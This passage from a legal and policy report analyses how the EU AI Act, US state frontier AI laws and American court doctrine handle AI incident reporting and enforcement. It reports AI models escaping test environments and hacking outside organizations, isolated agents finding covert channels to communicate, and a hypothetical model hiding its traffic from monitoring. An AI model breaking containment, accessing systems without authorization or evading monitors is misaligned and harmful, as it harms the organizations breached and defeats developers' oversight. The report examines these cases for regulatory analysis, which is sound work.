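| Trained it from scratch and used it for work that its products depend on | Probably not covered | Covered |
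| Trained it from scratch and only tested it | Not covered | Not covered |

Critics worry about the gap in the last row. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that because legislators were thinking of finished products, the market trigger leaves out models at the stage when this kind of accident happens.

Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions" from the Act, but the accidental escape of OpenAI's models onto a real company's servers doesn't fit the definition of such testing well. The Act defines it as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory in order to gather data, and OpenAI meant to keep its models inside a simulated environment. The wording therefore leads to the strange result that a careful trial with real customers falls under the Act while an uncontrolled break-in does not.

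Even if the Act covers a model, its provider must report only a "serious" incident. The Act's definition includes serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but it doesn't mention hacking as such. The code fills this in by asking signatories to send a first report within five days when a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act did require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, but that it may not require a company to report the next one. OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach and also disclosed it publicly, so its conduct did not test the limits of the duty. (California and New York have written their own reporting duties, which the next section examines.)

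### The AI Office's first requests

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI prepared for this date by explaining, days earlier, how its safety and security work matched the EU's code for general-purpose AI.

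The AI Office used its new powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, found that the Office now expected companies to have their documents ready, after a year in which it had been very cooperative. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it learn about internal models that no customer has seen.

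By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as the first enforcement test of the Act. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of.

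Lawyers quoted in the coverage objected that the Act's research exemption covers testing. They may be right about a model that a company has only tested, but the AI Office can ask its questions without settling that point. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in Europe, and they have a duty under the Act to manage the risks of those models throughout development. How a company contains its models during tests is relevant to that duty. The Commission would need to defend a broad reading of the Act only if it tried to penalize a company for what an unreleased model did.

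So far, the Commission has not stretched the Act by asking, but it has put itself in a position to do so later. Companies that want to avoid a dispute may extend their safety procedures to internal models even if no ruling requires it.

### Thirty-six evaluators

A staff shortage could weaken the Act even if the AI Office interprets it correctly and nobody decides to weaken it. The Office's unit for evaluating models has 36 staff. The first requests reportedly went to more than 30 providers, so the unit has roughly one person per provider, and some providers release several models a year. Testing a model to check its safety report takes much more work than reading the report, so if the unit is overstretched, it will probably rely on companies' own evaluations.

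The Office can get help from a scientific panel of independent experts, which can alert it to dangerous models, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. These experts should help the Office choose which models to examine, but they may not help much with a long investigation, in which officials have to understand a company's internal systems well enough to notice what is missing from its answers.

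National governments have been slower. The Act gave them until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce its other rules, yet by March 2026 only a few had named the contact points that companies, the public and the Commission were supposed to use. The delay matters more for the AI products that national authorities must check than for the most capable models, which only the Commission supervises. But failing to name authorities on time is still a departure from the mandate, which these same governments helped to adopt through the Council.

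### Why the Digital Omnibus is different

The largest change to the Act so far came from the legislature. Under the original text, duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, would have started on August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery a year later. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. It did not delay the start of the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models.

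Supporters of the original dates lost up to sixteen months of protection, more than most agencies take away by missing a deadline. Coalition drift describes the change better, because voters had elected a new Parliament in June 2024, three months after the old one approved the Act. It is not agency drift, because the Parliament and the Council had the authority to change the duties and did so by the same kind of vote that had created them.

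However, the Commission itself proposed the postponement in November 2025, arguing that companies could not comply without technical standards that were running late. European standards bodies were responsible for the standards, but the Commission then missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidance on which uses count as high-risk. If legislators had refused to postpone, companies would have faced duties in August without the documents meant to explain them. An agency that falls behind can therefore leave a legislature with little choice but to make the delay lawful.

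## Where can the state laws on frontier AI be reinterpreted?

Lawyers in Europe disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that no customer has used. California, New York and Illinois mostly avoided that dispute by applying their laws to a company once it starts training a large enough model. But the company still makes the first judgment about whether an incident was serious enough to report, based on a few phrases in the law.

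### What the three laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, all three have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms.

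A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and send officials confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

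California and New York require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but they penalize only large developers for failing to do so. A start-up that had little revenue but trained a huge model with investors' money could ignore the duty without risking a fine under either law.

The table compares the main provisions. Its Illinois entries rely partly on summaries in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) and in *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, published by the Illinois Senate Democrats, the sponsor's party.

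| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers, for models with some link to the state | Frontier developers |
| What triggers a report | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
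| Who enforces | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Attorney general |
| Independent audits | None required | None required | Yearly for large developers, from 2028 |
| What the public sees | Frameworks, release reports and yearly incident totals | Frameworks, release reports and yearly incident totals | Frameworks, release reports and some audit results |

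California and New York require incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury to be reported within 24 hours to whichever public safety authority is appropriate.

The state laws on frontier AI are modest. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that stricter state proposals failed while those that mirrored industry practice passed. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But flexible laws also leave more open to interpretation.

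Even the deadlines for reporting incidents need interpreting. A company's engineers might find clear evidence of an incident on day 0, and its lawyers might conclude on day 20 that it meets the legal definition. New York requires a report within three days of when the company learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so the report is due on day 3. California requires one within 15 days of when the company "discovers" the incident. The report is due on day 15 if that means discovering the facts, or on day 35 if it means concluding that the facts meet the definition.

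New York's legislature gave an office the authority to settle such questions by rule, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California's SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services make rules only to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered. Legislators replaced that power with yearly advice from the state's technology department, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). California officials therefore have less room to depart from what the legislature intended, but they cannot update the 10²⁶ threshold if it becomes obsolete.

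### Five phrases that could shrink or stretch the duties

The California and New York laws define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

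A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

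Only the item on deception clearly covers a near miss, so much of the value of incident reporting depends on how people read it.

**"Deceptive techniques"** could mean only those that mislead the developer, such as falsifying a log. It could also cover any covert way around a monitor, such as sending messages through a channel nobody was watching. The narrower reading is closer to ordinary English, but it would exclude a model that exploited a gap in its controls without misleading anyone, however much damage it could then have done.

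The reporting exception covers tests **"designed to elicit this behavior,"** because developers deliberately provoke models to misbehave in tests and officials don't need a report each time a test works. The exception could cover only tests of whether a model deceives its overseers, or any test that invites dangerous conduct, such as hacking. The narrower reading fits the grammar better, since "this behavior" refers back to deceiving the developer. Under the broader reading, a company could leave almost anything that went wrong in its security laboratory out of its reports.

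The laws do not give a baseline for judging whether a risk has **"materially increased."** Suppose a developer thought its model had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and raises its estimate to 1.2 percent after the model escapes. The risk has grown by a fifth, or by 0.2 percentage points, and a lawyer could argue that either figure is material or immaterial. Under a narrow reading, a company that had already rated its model as very dangerous could argue that the escape did not raise its estimate of the risk, and so avoid reporting an incident that a company that had rated its model as safer would have to report. Under a wide reading, any real-world defeat of a company's controls would count as evidence of increased risk.

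**"A single incident."** Copies of one model might break into 300 companies in a month and do $5 million of damage to each. No break-in comes near the threshold on its own, but together they add up to $1.5 billion if the whole campaign counts as one incident. The choice of reading affects what AI developers must plan for as well as what they must report. The wide reading is persuasive if the copies were working together, but much less so if 300 unconnected criminals were using the same model.

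SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including outside testing and the risks of internal use, and that word can be read narrowly or widely. On a narrow reading, a company might comply by writing that it does not use outside testers. The Assembly committee's analysis supports this reading, since it says developers must disclose "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. On a wide reading, a developer needs a real procedure for each subject. New York's text leans toward the wide reading because a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the subjects.

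Companies can also change their frameworks without anyone's approval, though they must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. A company that finds one of its commitments inconvenient can therefore remove it openly instead of reinterpreting it.

### An escape in which nobody is hurt

A large developer is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. The model gets out of its test environment, reaches the internet and copies files from a software company's servers. Engineers notice the next morning. Nobody is hurt, and the repairs cost $2 million. (OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, discussed in the previous section, was broadly similar.)

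The rules on stolen weights and loss of control do not apply, because both require death or bodily injury. It is also hard to argue that a catastrophic risk has materialized. The definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks, but this one caused $2 million in harm and the threshold is $1 billion.

The developer therefore owes a report only if the model used deceptive techniques, the exception for evaluations does not apply, and the escape showed materially increased catastrophic risk. To justify not reporting, it needs to show only that one of these conditions is not met. Illinois's definitions are nearly identical, so they should lead to the same answers.

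| How one reads the deception rule | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions read in favor of reporting | Due within 15 days | Due within 72 hours | Due within 72 hours |
| "Deceptive" requires misleading the developer, and the model merely found an open connection | Not due | Not due | Not due |
| The exception covers any test that invites hacking | Not due | Not due | Not due |
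| The escape must reveal a risk the developer had not already recognized | Not due, if it had | Not due, if it had | Not due, if it had |

If the model disguised its traffic or hid its actions from the monitoring software, the better reading is that a report is due. The developer had designed a test of hacking, not deception, and a model that can hide an attack on a real company has shown something important about its risks. If the model only used a connection that someone forgot to block, a report probably isn't due, because calling that deceptive reads the word too broadly. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) reports that in the real breach, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found an unintended way to communicate. That case is harder to classify, because the agents got around a control but it is debatable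 whether they deceived anyone.

Other evidence about SB 53 is mixed. Legislators directed that it "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", and they wanted the government to learn of dangerous capabilities as they emerged, which favors reporting. But according to the Assembly committee, they also narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. And they included property damage from stolen weights in the definition for whistleblowers but not in the one for incident reports. The difference may be a drafting slip, but it weakens the argument that the reporting duty covers every costly accident.

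The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was clearer. It counted a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" as a safety incident, according to the National Law Review. A model breaking out of its test environment fits that description, though the developer could still have disputed how much risk the failure showed. This version also allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. After Governor Kathy Hochul sought changes, legislators replaced the text with one closer to California's. If New York officials decide in 2027 that a quiet escape need not be reported, they may be applying the compromise that legislators accepted rather than reinterpreting the law.

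New York's RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. If a Californian developer's model breaks into servers in Manhattan, a regulator who reads the law widely would treat the model as operating there, while one who reads it narrowly would consider only where the developer meant it to run. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* points out that SB 53 has no such express limit.

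### What state officials have done so far

New York's new office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. In September 2026 Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). Staff at the Department of Financial Services were already working on the law, and Hochul said more full-time staff would follow.

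DIGIT opened a registration portal on November 10, and large developers must register by January 1. A week after the portal opened, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit led by Cristy Phillips to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit was still hiring. Large developers will pay DIGIT's costs, so the office has a source of money tied to the law.

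That is more preparation than New York City's hiring-software law seems to have received, but James's unit may not see every incident report. DIGIT only has to "consider" passing reports to the attorney general, so an incident it treats as minor might never reach the lawyers who could disagree. Illinois reduced that risk by having developers report to its attorney general as well as its emergency agency.

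Many practical choices about how to carry out California's SB 53 are still open. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, lists which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. It also recommends that the state ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents, which is sensible because few near misses clearly fall under the law's definition. One of the report's contributors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

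### Why confidential reports make drift harder to see

In California and New York, the public cannot use open-records laws to obtain incident reports or the summaries of risks from internal models. There are good reasons for this. A detailed account of how a model escaped might help someone repeat it, and companies may write more frankly if competitors can't read the result.

But secrecy also hides how officials and companies interpret the law. Suppose developers have ten incidents in a year that a broad reading of the law would cover, but they report only one. The state's annual summary gives only anonymous totals, so it would show one incident. A reader could not tell whether the models were safe, the companies had read "deceptive" narrowly, or officials had quietly accepted that reading. California must publish these summaries annually starting in January 2027, and New York starting in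 January 2028.

Outsiders also cannot easily force the issue in court. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties for failing to report, and the RAISE Act does not give private parties a right to sue. The software company in the example could itself report the break-in to officials, since both laws let members of the public report incidents. But officials are only required to review reports from developers. They may choose whether to review the victim's report, even though it might be the best evidence that a developer stayed silent.

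Employees are another possible source of information. SB 53 protects those whose work includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation, but legislators dropped contractors from the bill. New York's law has no whistleblower protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Illinois's audits may help most. From 2028, an independent auditor will examine each large developer every year, and the law sets requirements for the auditor's access and for publishing the results. An auditor who saw a company's internal incident log could notice that the company had dismissed nine escapes as unreportable. How much the audits reveal will depend on what auditors check and how much of their findings companies publish.

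States could also share confidential reports with each other. Narayan proposes doing this through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The RAISE Act allows DIGIT to send reports to other government bodies without making them public. If several states shared reports, officials could at least spot a developer that had reported an incident to one state but not to another.

### Federal pressure through older laws

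In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed federal agencies to look for ways to challenge or override state AI laws. The order's rationale is that state regulation creates a patchwork of 50 regimes that is especially hard on start-ups, according to the UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. That argument is weaker against the three frontier laws than against state AI laws in general. MultiState reports that the three are nearly identical, that their heaviest duties don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that OpenAI has endorsed the approach as the basis for a national standard.

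Congress could have overridden the states itself, but two attempts failed, as Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, recounts. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a provision from a budget bill that would have tied some federal broadband money to a pause on state AI laws. The order then asked four agencies to work with the laws they already had:

- The Justice Department was to sue states, for example on the ground that their laws interfere with interstate commerce. It set up a task force for this in January 2026.
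- The Commerce Department was to identify the most burdensome state laws and, as far as the law allowed, deny those states leftover money from a 2021 broadband program.
- The FCC was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.

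The Federal Trade Commission's task has little to do with state frontier AI laws, which do not dictate what models output. SB 53 and the RAISE Act even share an aim with the commission's consumer protection statute, since both state laws forbid developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

An FCC standard would affect the main requirements of the state laws, which mostly concern reporting and disclosure. But Congress gave the FCC power over communications by wire and radio, and a company's safety plan for an AI model is neither. A federal appeals court has also limited how far the FCC can block state rules in areas it does not regulate. In 2019 the court struck down the FCC's blanket ban on state net-neutrality rules because the agency had given up the authority it would have needed to impose such rules itself.

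Using the broadband money against state AI laws would clearly turn a mandate to another purpose. Congress created the program in 2021 to connect homes to the internet, and nothing in that basic purpose suggests a link to AI safety. The Senate's 2025 vote doesn't prove what Congress meant in 2021, but it makes it difficult to argue that legislators wanted the program used this way. The threat of losing the money could still work, because a state may repeal or soften a law to avoid a long court case over its funding.

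The Justice Department can sue without stretching an old regulatory statute, but a 2023 Supreme Court decision makes its argument about interstate commerce harder to win. The Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs affected. New York's AI law requires a link to the state, which should make it easier to defend than California's.

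The order did not by itself override any state law. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* advises companies to treat the California and New York requirements as fully in force, since a challenge would need further agency action or a court case. In March 2026, the White House followed the order with a policy framework that asked Congress for a federal standard. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) still called the state laws' future unclear in August, but New York opened its registration portal in November.

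Federal officials could also influence how the state laws are applied through the states' own provisions. California and New York can accept a federal reporting standard in place of their own if it is "substantially equivalent" or stricter. A state office under pressure could interpret that phrase loosely and accept a weaker standard. New York would still receive copies of the federal reports, but California's law does not require this.

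SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer. A narrow reading would cover only contracts that make compliance impossible, such as one that forbids disclosing a classified incident. A broad reading might also cover an ordinary confidentiality clause. Under that reading, federal agencies could exempt a developer from parts of California's law through the contracts they use to buy its models, without a new statute, a public rule or a court case.

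## Can courts and legislatures bring an agency back to its mandate?

A court can strike down an agency's reading of a statute, and a legislature can rewrite the statute. American courts and Congress have each done so within a year or two of an agency's decision. But most people who sue agencies are the ones the agencies regulate, so courts more readily correct an agency that does too much than one that does too little.

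### Who decides what an unclear statute means?

For forty years, American judges often left that decision to the agency. The rule came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a dispute over whether a "stationary source" of air pollution meant each machine in a factory or the whole factory. If it meant the whole factory, a company could add a dirtier machine without a permit as long as it cut emissions elsewhere on the site.

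Under the Supreme Court's two-step test, a judge first asked whether Congress had settled the precise question. If it had, the judge enforced Congress's answer. If it hadn't, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if the judge preferred another.

The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled Chevron. Six justices held that the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law on how agencies work and how courts review them, requires judges to decide "all relevant questions of law" themselves. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that every statute has a single best meaning, fixed when the legislature enacts it, and that an unclear phrase doesn't by itself give an agency power to choose the meaning. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that Congress knows its statutes will have gaps and would usually rather have experts fill them. One of her examples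 was a dispute over squirrels in Washington State under a law protecting "distinct" populations of a species. She doubted that Congress had fixed any best meaning of "distinct" for that case.

Suppose the imaginary AI law requires tests before "release", and the agency decides that a trial with a hundred customers is a release. Under Chevron, a judge who thought the word could be read either way would have upheld the agency's rule. Now the judge has to decide whether a trial is a release. If the law instead said "release, as the agency defines it", the judge would decide only whether the definition stayed within the power Congress had granted and whether the agency had reasoned properly.

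Even without such a clause, judges still defer to agencies on facts and policy choices. On legal questions, an agency's reading may persuade them if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent, a standard from *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944). A reading is especially useful if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has kept it ever since. If an AI regulator found that a model could help hackers break into banks, a court would probably accept the finding. But the agency would have to persuade the judge that this makes the model "powerful" under the statute, because that is a legal question.

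*Loper Bright* left earlier rulings in place, even those that relied on deference. The 2006 decision that let the FCC extend the wiretap law to broadband therefore still stands, though judges considering the question for the first time today might decide it differently.

### When the question is a major one

The Supreme Court had already stopped deferring to agencies on the largest questions. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" to claim power of great economic or political significance, and a broad phrase that could cover the policy is not enough. *Tossing Sand In The Regulatory Gears* (Mendelson, 2024) describes how the Court applied this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Congress had told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency counted a shift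 from coal to cleaner fuels as part of that system. The Court conceded that the word "system" could cover this but rejected the plan, partly because the agency had not used the provision that way before.

Mendelson objects that this counts novelty against an agency, even though agencies usually make new policies because of new problems. The objection is serious for AI because almost any AI rule an agency makes under an old statute will be new. For example, President Trump asked the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, which would need clear authorization in laws written for wire and radio.

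The limits on stretching old statutes apply to presidents as well. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a law on economic emergencies did not let the president impose tariffs, even though it allowed him to "regulate" importation. The six justices in the majority disagreed sharply about the role of the major questions doctrine, according to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026). The decision shows why independent courts matter more now that the president can dictate how agencies interpret the law and dismiss commissioners who resist.

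However, challengers can use the major questions doctrine only against an agency that claims too much power, not against one that refuses to act.

### The net neutrality reversals

Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The FCC's power to impose them has depended on two definitions in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. A "telecommunications service" transmits information of the user's choosing without changing it, and the FCC can regulate its provider much as it regulates a telephone company. An "information service" offers a "capability" for storing, retrieving or processing information, and the FCC can't regulate its provider that way.

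Congress did not change those definitions, but the FCC changed its mind about broadband three times.

| FCC decision | How it classified broadband | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| 2002, for cable | Information service | Supreme Court upheld it in 2005, under Chevron |
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | D.C. Circuit upheld it, under Chevron |
| 2018 | Information service | D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2019, under Chevron |
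| 2024 | Telecommunications service | Sixth Circuit struck it down in January 2025, after *Loper Bright* |

Each reversal followed a change of president. The Sixth Circuit ended the cycle in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) by choosing a single reading of the 1996 Act. The judges reasoned that a provider offers an information service if it gives customers the capability to store or retrieve information, even if it doesn't store or retrieve anything itself. A broadband subscription gives customers that capability because it lets them retrieve films from Netflix's servers. The FCC objected that by this logic a telephone company also offers an information service, because callers get information from the people they call. The judges answered that the Act's definition covers recorded information, such as computer data, while a telephone company carries speech as the callers produce it.

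That answer is reasonable, but the case was still close. The Supreme Court had found the key phrase ambiguous in 2005, and the D.C. Circuit had accepted both readings. The Sixth Circuit's ruling made the law more stable, but it gave three judges a choice that had previously belonged to whichever commission was in office.

The second half of the ruling matters more for AI. Another provision lets the FCC regulate mobile services connected to "the public switched network" and says the FCC will define such terms by regulation. When Congress wrote this in 1993, people generally understood the network to be the telephone system. The FCC updated its definition to include internet addresses because people now make calls over the internet. The judges rejected the update, reasoning that "the" referred to one particular network and that nothing in the statute let the FCC change the original meaning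 to suit new technology.

This part of the ruling is hard to reconcile with *Loper Bright*, which lists statutes that give an agency power to define a term among its examples of a real grant of discretion. The FCC's power must have some limit, or it could define anything as a telephone network. But if an agency with express power to define a term can't update the definition when the technology changes, that power is much weaker than it seems. The full Sixth Circuit declined to rehear the case in March 2025, and that August the rules' supporters decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *In re: MCP No. 185*. Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* notes that state net neutrality laws remained in force.

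Net neutrality is also an unusual case. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash*, by Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack, tests the claim that Chevron encouraged constant reversals. It looks at regulations that the D.C. Circuit upheld between 2004 and 2024 as reasonable readings of unclear statutes, and finds that agencies rarely abandoned those readings later.

### Who can sue?

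To bring a case in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. A developer facing an unlawful testing rule can easily show this, because it will have to pay for the tests. It is much harder for a member of the public who wants an agency to require more tests, because she would have to show that an untested model is likely to harm her in particular and that testing would probably prevent it. This is especially difficult when a law is meant to prevent rare catastrophes, because her injury looks speculative before the catastrophe and a court can't undo it afterwards.

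Even when a plaintiff has standing, courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners awaiting execution by lethal injection had asked the FDA to stop states from using drugs it had not approved for that purpose, and the FDA had declined. The Court reasoned that an agency has to choose how to spend limited resources. It left room for exceptions, for instance where a statute gives the agency guidelines for enforcement, or where the agency's general policy is so extreme that it abdicates its responsibilities.

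The president's year-long refusal to enforce the TikTok law against any company seems to fit that last exception. But someone with standing would have had to sue. A competing video app might have shown that it lost advertising to TikTok, but an ordinary user worried about Chinese influence probably could not have shown a concrete injury.

In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court further limited suits over agency inaction. A statute required the Bureau of Land Management to manage certain land in Utah "so as not to impair" its suitability as wilderness. Environmental groups sued, arguing that the bureau was letting off-road vehicles damage the land. The justices ruled unanimously that a court can compel only a discrete action that the law requires. The bureau had to protect the land, but the statute let it decide how, and a general order to comply would have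 left judges supervising its daily work. *The Shrinking Scope of Judicial Review* (Konrad, 2025) treats this as a narrow reading of a law that lets courts compel action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed".

The Supreme Court has used an FCC deadline to illustrate what judges can do. Congress gave the FCC six months to write certain regulations. If the FCC had missed the deadline, a court could have ordered it to issue them promptly, but could not have dictated their content. Courts' power to enforce the first federal mandates on AI is also limited. The White House budget office had to give agencies guidance by October 2021, and a court can enforce that sort of duty if it finds a plaintiff with standing. But it can't enforce an instruction to "consider" AI as a research priority.

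### When a law's beneficiaries won

The people a law was meant to protect sometimes win in court. In 2003 the EPA refused a petition to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. It argued that the Clean Air Act didn't cover these gases and that regulating them would be unwise even if it did. Massachusetts sued, along with other states and environmental groups, and showed that rising seas were taking its coastal land. The Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4 in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). It ordered the agency to justify its decision with reasons the statute allowed, but did not require it to set limits. The EPA set its first limits in 2010.

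Pediatricians and health organizations also won a case about non-enforcement. In August 2017 the FDA announced that companies already selling e-cigarettes could wait until 2022 to apply for the review that tobacco law requires. The groups sued, and in May 2019 a federal judge in Maryland struck down the announcement because the FDA had suspended a legal requirement for a whole class of products. *Heckler* did not shield the announcement from review, since it went beyond a decision to leave one company alone. The judge then set a deadline for applications, which he later extended to September 2020 because of the pandemic.

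These two cases show that the asymmetry is a strong tendency with exceptions. In both, the plaintiffs could challenge a formal decision, whereas an agency that quietly opens no cases gives its critics much less to challenge. The Supreme Court distinguishes between failing to act and formally denying a request, so people who want an AI agency to act may do better to petition it for a specific rule and sue if it refuses. In its food-labeling case, Natural Grocers similarly had a written exemption to compare with the statute. It also had costs of its own, which most shoppers would not have.

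### Correcting the European Commission

In the European Union, the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act are hard to challenge directly because they aren't binding. For that reason, the EU's Court of Justice dismissed Belgium's attempt to annul a Commission recommendation on online gambling in 2018. National judges can ask the Court whether guidelines are valid when the question comes up in a case, as French judges did in a dispute over banking guidelines that the Court decided in 2021. But only the Commission enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, so disputes about them may rarely start in a national court.

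A developer can wait until the Commission makes a binding decision, such as a fine, and then argue that the guidelines misread the Act. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This protects developers from too broad a reading, but waiting for a penalty to find out what the law means is risky.

A reading that is too narrow is harder to correct. Parliament, the Council and each member state can sue the Commission for failing to act, but they must first call on it to act. Sweden used this power when the Commission missed a December 2013 deadline for criteria to identify chemicals that disrupt hormones. The EU's General Court ruled against the Commission two years after the deadline, and in 2017 the Commission adopted criteria for the products at issue. As in the United States, a missed deadline made the case much easier. If the Commission accepts a weak safety report from a developer,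 a government would struggle to identify an action that the Act required the Commission to take.

Individual members of Parliament can't use this power on the institution's behalf, so the legislators who protested against the AI code of practice in 2025 couldn't bring such a case themselves. Companies that build products on someone else's model can file a complaint with the AI Office, but the office doesn't have to open a case. Members of the public can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration but can't give the Commission orders.

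Parliament has more power when the Commission formally changes the law. If the Commission raised the 10²⁵ computing threshold through a delegated act, either Parliament or the Council could block the change. Neither can veto guidelines, including the one-third threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. A legislature can therefore have more control over a technical amendment than over guidance that determines who has to comply.

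### How Congress answered a ruling on drones

In 2012 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that it "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The ban covered unmanned aircraft that people flew for fun and kept within sight. Small drones then became much more popular, and safety incidents increased. In December 2015 the FAA required hobbyists to register, pay $5 and mark their drones with an identifying number. Those who didn't register faced fines and up to three years in prison.

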